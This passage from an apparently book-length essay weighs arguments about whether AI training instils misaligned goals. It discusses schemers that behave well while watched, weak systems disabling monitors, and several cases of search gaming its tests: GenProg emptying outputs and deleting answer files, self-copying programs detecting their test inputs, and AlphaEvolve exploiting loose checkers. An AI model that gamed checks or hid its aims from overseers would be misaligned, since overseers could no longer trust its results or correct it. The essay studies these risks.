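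Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a related result for networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network w units wide and d layers deep would explain the data, but the developers use one that is W wide and D deep, and choose its weights at random from all settings that fit. With n training examples, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new one is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

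w × d × W × D ÷ n

If the small network is 10 wide and 3 deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the product of their widths and depths is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. The reason, which is close to Hubinger's, is that an enormous number of weight settings make the large network reproduce the simple one, and these greatly outnumber the settings that fit the training data but fail elsewhere.

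This work refutes the idea that training picks evenly from all behaviours that fit the data, but it does much less to settle the dispute about schemers. The experiments and the theorem concern new examples of the same kind as the training data, which a schemer would also answer correctly. Training can be biased against memorising without being biased against models that give right answers for the wrong reasons.

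Some evidence suggests that a modest amount of data can change which goal a system learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes corrected this, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new data. But the program had no information about its training, so it could not have behaved well deliberately to hide a different goal.

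### Would training weed out would-be conquerors?

Carlsmith points out that until a system understands its situation, training penalises any goal beyond the episode that makes it sacrifice reward within the episode. The same reasoning gives a general argument against all-out maximisers, systems that would do anything to push one quantity as high as possible. Trying to take over the world benefits such a system only if it succeeds completely. A weak system that hoards computing power or disables its monitors will usually fail, and its developers will retrain or delete it. A maximiser also does worse at ordinary work, because it diverts effort to plotting or keeps perfecting an answer long after its users needed it.

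Selection of this kind can be very effective. If each update reduces a system's tendency to grab for control by 1 per cent, a thousand updates leave about 0.004 per cent of it. However, this only works if the tendency shows in the system's behaviour. A system that understands that it is weak and that its developers are watching would wait. It would lose almost no reward by waiting, so the updates would not reduce the tendency. Selection would then have removed the maximisers that acted recklessly and left any that waited.

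Those who trust training to select safe systems reply that a system taught over many updates not to harm people may have learned just that rule, which is simpler than a rule against harming people except when the system is sure to win. This is plausible, but it is a claim about inductive bias, and the experiments on image classifiers do not test it.

Waiting also helps a system only if its goal stays the same in the meantime. Suppose a system wants to maximise red paint, and developers are about to retrain it to make blue paint instead. By its current standards, its future is then worth almost nothing, so it has reason to act now even if its chance of success is very small. Such attempts would mostly fail, and developers would see them. Carlsmith raises a related doubt about schemers. Once a system performs well for strategic reasons, its behaviour no longer depends on which long-term goal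 it has, so further training might let that goal drift. A schemer that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with training. He thinks there are ways to avoid the problem, such as cooperation between AI systems with different goals, but considers several of them more speculative.

The argument depends on developers noticing bad behaviour and penalising it. If a company's system raises profits by breaking rules and the company ignores it, training selects for rule-breaking. A government that trains a system for conquest would reward the trait that selection is supposed to remove.

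### What reward does to a network

Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, questioned whether reinforcement learning produces maximisers. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that reward is a tool for changing a network and not necessarily the network's goal. A system that earns points for delivering parcels need not have a concept of points. If it never tampers with the counter that awards them, training won't reinforce tampering.

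This weakens any argument that a system will push X to the extreme because developers trained it to maximise X. By itself it does not show that the system is safe, and it does not rule out reward-seeking. A system that comes to understand its training might reliably get high scores by aiming for them, and training would then strengthen that aim too.

Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that even an explicit internal objective would make a system pursue it single-mindedly. They describe a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many possible plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it considered more and more plans, they expect it would eventually pick one that exploits a flaw in the scorer, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's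 managers, because the scorer was trained on ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

The example shows that strong internal search can produce nonsense instead of a clever plot, but it depends on a scorer that judges how a plan looks. A planner that used an accurate model of the world to predict the actual number of lawsuits would tend to score blackmail well if blackmail worked. Developers who want systems to finish long projects have an incentive to train them on outcomes rather than appearances, and Carlsmith expects them to train some systems deliberately for long-term goals. To lower the risk, he suggests using shorter training tasks and searching hard for bad goals, with situations designed to expose them, before the system can recognise a test.

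## Natural selection as a precedent

Natural selection is a search that has run for billions of years, and studying its results is one way to learn what goals a search produces. It is also the only known search whose products have reshaped the planet, so people who expect AI training to end badly often cite it.

### What selection favoured and what people want

Yudkowsky and Soares make the analogy in a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Over many generations, genes became more common if they helped their carriers reproduce. The resulting animals wanted things like food and sex, which usually led to offspring in their surroundings, but they did not want to spread their genes. Humans eventually became clever enough to invent contraceptives, which allow sex without offspring, and sucralose, which sweetens food without adding calories.

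Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same from AI. Gradient descent keeps whatever scores well, so they expect a trained system to want things that happened to go with high scores and, once it is powerful, to get them in ways that are no use to people. Their book concludes, in a very strong form of Mismatch, that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, quote this conclusion in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

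In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why selection did not give people a desire for genetic success. Part of the answer is that no one had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so there was no concept on which to base such a desire.

In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that plenty of people want children. They answer that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asked readers whether they would like to die and have their atoms turned into something that spread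 their genes as effectively as possible.

Contraception is a better example than DNA replacement or sucralose. The supplement imagines a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with different molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares think most parents would be delighted, which would show that they don't care about their genes. But selection favours heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. If the new machinery passed the family's traits on to grandchildren, the parents would have given up nothing that selection favours. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that obesity harms health and fertility, so replacing sugar with sucralose may well help people to reproduce.

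### When mutation and selection follow the slope

How much the precedent is worth depends on how similar the two searches are. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple form of mutation and selection turns into gradient descent when the mutations are very small. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Add a small random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every weight in a neural network.
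2. Measure how much the network's error changes. Call the change ΔU.
3. Keep the mutation if the error did not rise. If it rose, keep the mutation with probability e^(−β × ΔU), and otherwise go back to the old weights.

The number β sets how strict the selection is. Mutations that raise the error are as common as mutations that lower it, but the procedure rejects some of them, and it rejects more of them where the error changes steeply. The weights therefore drift downhill. To a close approximation, the average change in a weight at each step is

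−(β × σ² ÷ 2) × slope

where the slope is how fast the error rises as that weight increases. This is the rule for gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Each weight also receives random noise of size σ at every step.

In one test, Whitelam and colleagues set β to 1,000 and σ to about 0.00045, which gives a learning rate of 0.0001. For a weight with a slope of 1, the drift per step is less than a quarter of the noise. But drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the two are equal after about 20 steps. In another test, they averaged 100 runs of mutation and selection on a network with 7,489 weights and got nearly the same network as with gradient descent. The results no longer matched when the mutations were too large.

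Applying this to living things takes more assumptions. Fitness has to be a fixed function of the genome, and the genome has to be a fixed-length list of continuous numbers. Mutations have to be tiny and equally likely in every direction. The simplest version has a single line of descent with no exchange of genes, though a large, thoroughly mixed population also works if it never splits into separate species. None of these assumptions is quite true in nature. A gazelle's fitness depends on how fast the local cheetahs are, and the cheetahs are evolving too, so fitness is not a fixed function of the gazelle's genome. Training an AI system against copies of itself also involves a changing objective, unlike ordinary gradient descent.

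The noise also differs. In stochastic gradient descent, one unusual training example can change thousands of weights in a coordinated way, whereas Whitelam and colleagues' mutations change each weight independently.

A further objection is that the equivalence is too easy to obtain. Any search that takes tiny steps and has no built-in preference for one direction can respond only to the local slope, so in that limit it must look like gradient descent. The theorem gives good grounds for calling both processes local searches that make blind changes and keep what works, but it doesn't show that they produce the same goals. It also applies only to whatever the search alters directly. Whitelam and colleagues mutated the weights of a network, whereas evolution mutates genes, which are not the connections in a brain.

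### Genes, brains and lifetimes

Genes build a brain that then learns for itself. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that will do the acting. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that this one difference explains both the sudden rise of human abilities and the human indifference to genetic fitness. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead and its alignment fails to keep up.)

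On abilities, Pope treats every lifetime as a separate training run. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. When the person dies, nearly everything the brain learned is lost, and selection takes one small step. Culture let people pass some of that learning on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives each generation, Pope calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers can't make a comparable gain by saving learning that was previously lost, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large network. Pope accepts that AI progress could still accelerate sharply, for instance if AI systems do AI research, but the evidence for that has to come from AI research, not prehistory. His argument weakens the case for a sudden jump in Capability but leaves open how far it will eventually go.

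The usual analogy about goals treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope objects that people today learn from birth in the modern world, so they and their ancestors are the results of two different training runs. Barnett and colleagues add that evolution resembles training an algorithm that itself trains a network, a process that should be expected to produce surprises. They think human learning is a closer parallel to gradient descent. Someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably learn to think so too.

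That example is one of the more predictable results of human upbringing. But siblings raised in the same house disagree about politics and religion, and *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the book's supplement, treats this variety as a bad sign for engineers who need the same result every time.

How much Pope's objection matters also depends on how much of human motivation is innate. Byrnes, answering a question from CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its rewards. He noted that Steven Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give a smaller role to learning within a lifetime. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to their view.

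Pope seems right about the structure, but his correction does not remove the whole problem. Genes help to set what a brain finds rewarding, and a reward for sweetness that worked well when sugar was scarce works badly in a supermarket. A developer who writes a reward for one setting and uses it in another can make the same mistake. On this reading, the precedent is decent evidence that proxies fail when circumstances change, but weaker evidence that training on a good objective will instil a bad goal.

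### A narrow genome and the origins of kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection works through a genome, while gradient descent works on the whole network. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that this difference makes matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and selection could add only a handful of bits to it per generation. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Genes that made people actually care about their friends were a compact way to make them look like good friends, so some people ended up honest even when nobody was watching. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights on every batch of text. It has room for an enormous number of separate patterns of friendly conversation, so it has less need for the shortcut of actual care.

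They suggest that empathy also began as a shortcut. Early humans could predict what others would do by using their own brains to simulate them, and the simulation made them feel some of what the other person felt, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. A language model starts without a humanlike brain to reuse, so it has to learn about people from the outside, and it can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk itself.

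This is a reasonable argument against expecting kindness to appear by itself, but developers train for kind behaviour directly. The extra capacity can help them, since a network with room for a complete guide to lying also has room for a detailed account of what people want. Ancestral brains had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas language models have concepts such as honesty and human welfare because they were trained on millions of pages about them. That removes one obstacle to instilling the right goal, although a system can understand a value well and still not act on it.

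Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of raising AI systems in imitation tribes to give them human values. They expect that evolution itself, if restarted from something like a jellyfish, would produce different values. That is a good reason not to copy human prehistory, but it also makes human history a poor guide to what any other search, including gradient descent, will produce.

### Long tasks and a single score

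The gap between the two processes may be narrowing. When a language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, gradient descent can compare each prediction with the correct word. The supplement points out that such a model can do little thinking between words. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 126 layers with about four sequential operations in each, so it can take at most about 500 steps in sequence before it must produce a word. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the "wild guess" that models of that year were huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, and say that better training on long chains of reasoning might close the gap with human thought.

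Reinforcement learning on long tasks would also make the comparison with evolution closer. If a system takes 10,000 actions to build a piece of software and receives one pass-or-fail score at the end, that score carries at most 1 bit of information about all those actions, close to the few bits that selection gained from a human generation. The system makes plans, tries things and learns from the results as it works, and the score does not distinguish between good and bad reasons for success. If it also keeps notes from one task to the next, it has a rudimentary form of culture. Pope himself thought that systems which refine their own training data were the riskier route to rapid progress, because the feedback could move them away from human values.

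The resemblance is still only partial. Developers can score the intermediate steps as well as the result, can read the notes, and usually start with a model that has already learned from human writing. Each gives them influence that natural selection never had over a human childhood.

### Breeding dogs instead of evolving apes

Some critics think selective breeding is a better analogy than natural selection. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as a developer chooses the training data and the reward. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into dogs, most of which are affectionate and rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The breeds that do attack were often bred for aggression. Gradient descent should in principle do better than a dog breeder, who has to wait for a useful mutation or combination of genes to appear.

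Border collies don't care about their genetic fitness, but this doesn't matter to breeders, who wanted dogs that herd sheep and got them. Breeders also correct their mistakes over time, for example by not breeding from dogs that bite. Barnett and colleagues put great weight on this sort of gradual correction.

The analogy with dog breeding also has weaknesses. Breeders who selected bulldogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe, a familiar kind of over-optimisation of a proxy. More seriously, dogs have never understood what breeders were doing and could not have stopped them. A breeder whose dogs were cleverer than people would have to worry that they were behaving well only until they had puppies. Even sincere affection might not be enough, because a superintelligent dog that loved having an owner might build one it preferred to a human.

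Breeding is therefore evidence that selection can produce creatures that suit the people directing it. But all of this evidence comes from animals that those people could easily control, so we can learn little from it about the systems that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

(A different argument, which Boudry and Friederich examine in *The Selfish Machine?*, is that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. That concerns competition among systems after people have built them, not what training resembles.)

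### Which score to compare

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* estimates that humans, measured by population, have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. The essay argues that if evolution's objective was to make copies of genes, the rise of human intelligence was a success by that measure, regardless of how individuals feel about contraception. It adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, there should be ruins left by intelligent species that died out, and nobody has found any.

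Critics replied in the comments that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations, and that the two can conflict. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than other members of the species but also harms carriers and non-carriers alike, so that the population shrinks by a fifth each generation once every animal has the gene. The gene spreads to every animal, and the species then dies out. Measured by the relative spread of their genes, people do badly, since many could easily leave more descendants and choose not to.

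*Evolutionary Success* (2023) argues that a species can succeed by one standard and fail by another. The essay's measure is the right one for judging whether the human leap in ability has so far been a disaster for human genes, and by that measure it has not. But the essay's argument from missing ruins is weak, because only one species is known to have reached the stage at which the failure could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the gap between human wants and reproduction to widen as technology improves, so success by this measure today would not settle the matter for them. Selection might eventually correct falling birth rates by favouring people who want large families, but that would take many generations, and culture changes much faster.

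The analogy also depends on what genetic fitness corresponds to in AI. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that fitness describes how strongly selection acts and was never its target. Selection reinforced particular traits, such as hunger and attachment to one's children, and most people have those. Turner made much the same argument about reward. On this view, a person who doesn't care about gene frequencies resembles a delivery system that doesn't care about its points but may still care about delivering parcels, which is what its developers wanted. The analogy therefore needs cases in which the reinforced traits themselves have bad results when circumstances change, not just indifference to the score. Contraception is such a case only from the point of view of someone who wanted the children it prevents.

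### What one precedent can support

Natural selection is most useful as evidence about abilities. Human brains evolved for life as hunter-gatherers, yet people eventually used them to design rockets and reach the Moon. A search can evidently produce abilities that extend far beyond anything it selected for, which supports Capability. The precedent supports Reach less strongly, because human ancestors lived in the open world from the start and had to deal with weather, predators and one another. It fits an AI agent that developers train on varied work with real tools much better than it fits a planner that can only reorder addresses.

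The precedent also shows that having the wrong goal need not leave a system too confused to become powerful. People never acquired the goal of spreading their genes, yet wanting food, safety, status and knowledge was enough for them to dominate the planet. Mismatch therefore does not protect against Capability or Reach, at least when the mismatched goals still give an agent reasons to learn and to gather resources.

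Mismatch itself has, in a sense, millions of cases, since no other animal wants genetic fitness either. A reed warbler, for example, will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. But all these animals came from one process, which worked through genes, had no designer to notice mistakes and acted on brains that could not have understood its criterion. Studying another million species would not show whether a process that differs in these respects would have the same result.

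A rough calculation suggests how far the precedent should move someone who starts undecided. Suppose searches for capable agents instil the wrong goals either 90 per cent of the time or 30 per cent of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. Counting evolution as one failure raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 75 per cent. If there is also only an even chance that evolution and AI training are alike in the ways that matter, the probability that the higher rate applies to AI training is 62.5 per cent, halfway between the two. The inputs are invented, but the precedent would have to be a much closer match to justify "vanishingly unlikely". Natural selection cannot be rerun, though digital evolution provides small runs inside a computer.

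## Experiments with search confined to a task

Digital evolution applies mutation and selection to computer programs, simulated creatures or engineering designs. When researchers choose the objective, as they usually do in engineering work, they can compare the result with what they intended.

### The oscillator that turned out to be a radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, like the clock signal that synchronises a computer's parts. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so the engineer Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without capacitors. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the outcome.

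The algorithm had ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could connect them in any pattern. For each candidate, a computer set the switches and took 20 readings of the real circuit's output over 2 milliseconds. The score was

score = amplitude + k × steadiness × closeness to the target frequency

Amplitude is the strength of the output, steadiness is the lowest measured frequency divided by the highest, and k is a fixed weight. The target was 25 kHz. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to reward amplitude by itself, even when the output was only noise, to give the search something to improve.

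Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. A stray signal could score well by holding steady for about 2 milliseconds, the time a 25 kHz signal takes to complete 50 cycles.

Layzell had not supplied an aerial, so the circuits that worked as radios used the board's printed tracks, joined to an open switch. Other circuits depended on other laboratory equipment. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and some earlier circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them.

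The experiment used physical circuits and produced an unstable signal, but How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes a reliable sine wave and a search that escaped "the boundaries of the simulation", and presents the story as an omen of runaway AI. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect a circuit. The experiment does show that a search can exploit a badly chosen score through a part of the world that nobody had thought of as part of the task.

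### Passing the test without doing the job

Stories like this used to circulate mainly by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts, received 90 and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scoring each version by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks.

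Another account comes from Charles Ofria, who studied how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to detect those inputs and stop copying.

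Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs now only sometimes did the work that sped up their copying. A program that did it half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

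This resembles deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a different goal. But Ofria's programs did this without any understanding that they were being tested. Selection alone produced the pattern, because deleting programs that were fast in the test left those that were fast only outside it. This supports the earlier doubt about whether training would remove systems that would try to take over, since selection acts only on behaviour that appears in the test.

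Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking stories, so their collection cannot show how often such things happen. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In each of those cases the score or the test was faulty. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. In their experiment, an agent playing the video game CoinRun learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched exactly what the designers wanted.

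When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently on its way to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a system stops performing well in a new setting.

It is harder to identify the goal the agent had learned. One part of it, the actor, chose the moves, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor kept running right and went through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got that far, although the critic rated the spot in front of the wall more highly than the space beyond it. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals.

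Another of their experiments resembles Hubinger and colleagues' imagined maze of red doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's behaviour depended on the biases of the network and the training method.

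*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a remedy. Training normally maximises the average reward over all levels. If the coin lies somewhere unusual in one level in 1,000, an agent that ignores it there loses 10 points in that level but lowers its average by only 0.01, which may barely affect training. The alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. In this example, the largest regret stays at 10 until the agent learns to go for the coin.

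The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training nearly maximises average reward, but not when it nearly minimises the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were less prone to it than standard training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret. These methods can help only if the available training levels include some in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour.

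### Measuring over-optimisation

An anecdote can show that a search exploited a proxy, but not how much optimisation it took. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using the reward models that stand in for human judgement when developers train language models. Measuring true quality would have needed an enormous number of human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They could then optimise against a proxy as hard as they liked and check every result with the gold model.

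The experiments used two kinds of search. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the search keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is the same random sampling that found routes for the delivery van. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it writes answers that score higher on the proxy.

To put both on one scale, they used the KL divergence from the original model, measured in nats, a unit like the bit but with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling it has an exact formula:

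KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, which is 8.5 bits. Keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10 nats, so 60 times as much sampling adds only 4.1 nats.

One of the test questions was what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy, best-of-n sampling chose these answers:

| Answers sampled | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
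|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, while the gold score jumps about. Averaged over many questions, the gold score follows a smooth curve that rises and then declines. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

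best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α ÷ 2β for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, all the improvement has gone by the time d reaches twice its peak value, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, that takes about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

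In best-of-n sampling, quality declines very slowly after its peak as the number of samples grows. If quality peaked at the best of 1,000 answers, the improvement would not disappear until someone sampled about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced, and the KL divergence grows much faster.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The usual penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on quality as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

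Random errors in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the errors were independent of quality and both were normally distributed, harder selection would always raise quality, though by less than it raised the proxy score. If the errors varied as much as quality, half of each gain in proxy score would be a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained only on cases in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is similar to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

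The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what human judges choose and what they really want. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their curves to hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. The harm they measured was a worse answer to a question, which falls far short of Extremity.

### How much data a harder search needs

The same rise and fall occurs when developers adjust a language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with the language model GPT-4 judging quality.

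Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

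√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Searching harder improves results while K is smaller than ln M. Beyond that point the comparisons can't guide the search any further, and extra pressure risks over-optimisation. Supervising harder searches therefore takes many more comparisons. A thousand comparisons support about 6.9 nats, and supporting twice that takes a million. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 per cent.

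The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the gold model's verdicts. But for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of one. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written, and left tests with human judges and actual training to future work. Developers can use their result to estimate how much optimisation pressure a proxy can bear, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves allowed this only after someone had fitted α and β.

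### Loose checkers in mathematics

Language models can also make the mutations in an evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to write altered versions of the better ones, and scores each version with an automatic checker. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most cases it evolved programs that search for solutions rather than the solutions themselves, and each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best solution it could. This is the same kind of search as the dispatcher's search over route-planning programs, but with a language model proposing the changes.

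According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short for the remaining eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano estimated that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of these results, while the team, who were not experts in many of the fields, took a day or two. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported that the system helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and improved bounds for the travelling salesman problem, the general form of the van's route. These results are evidence for Capability within a narrow domain.

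The system also found ways to pass the checks without solving the problem. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a checker that tests only certain points will accept a function that dips below zero between them. Other exploits relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. Georgiev and colleagues do not say in their conclusions how often this happened. Georgiev's co-author, the mathematician Terence Tao, wrote in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the checking code.

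Tao's example is a search for polygons in which each corner is the same distance from four others. The team's first checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Any such tolerance leaves a loophole. If a checker ignores differences below a millionth, a cluster of points all within a millionth of each other will pass, because the checker treats all the distances between them as equal. Either exact arithmetic or a minimum distance between points would close that loophole.

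Besides stricter checkers, another remedy was independent proof. For one geometrical problem in three dimensions, a second AI system proved a formula for the size of AlphaEvolve's construction, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could verify. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* likewise requires AI discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science to have either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert's certification. Mathematics is the easiest case for such remedies because a correct proof establishes the result, whereas nobody can prove in the same way that an answer is helpful or that a company's plan is good for its customers.

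### What the searches could touch

Mismatch appeared in transistor circuits, self-copying programs, video games, language models and mathematics. These examples do not show how often it occurs, because people tend to publish the surprising ones. Gao and colleagues' curves, however, show that over-optimisation can be regular enough to predict. The researchers noticed the problem in each case and could often fix it, though Ofria needed three attempts.

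None of these results implies reach, because the searches could affect the world only through the candidates they proposed, such as switch settings, moves in a game or answers to a question. But their designers had not always understood what a candidate could interact with. The radio circuits picked up signals from outside the task, and the GenProg candidate deleted answer files outside the program it was supposed to repair.

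Even a very narrow output can have unexpected effects. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player, which could only name squares, won many games by choosing squares extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

These cases fall far short of what Reach requires in the argument for extinction. In each of them, the unexpected route raised the score at once, so a search that kept whatever scored well could find it by trial and error. A plan to take power from people would need many steps, and only the last would raise the score. A search that keeps only immediate improvements has little chance of assembling such a plan, whereas a system that plans ahead might. Language-model agents can plan, run code and use the internet, so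 their cheating needs separate study.

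## Experiments on whether learned cheating spreads in language models

A language model that learns to cheat on programming exercises may only cheat on more programming exercises, or it may also begin to deceive people or undermine supervision in unrelated work. Researchers test which happens by training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct and measuring its behaviour elsewhere. These experiments are the closest laboratory tests of Reach, although so far they have used only questions and simulated workplaces.

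### Insecure code and harmless tricks

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. About 20 per cent of the time, the resulting model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. When the wording of the questions evoked coding, the rate rose to 65 per cent.

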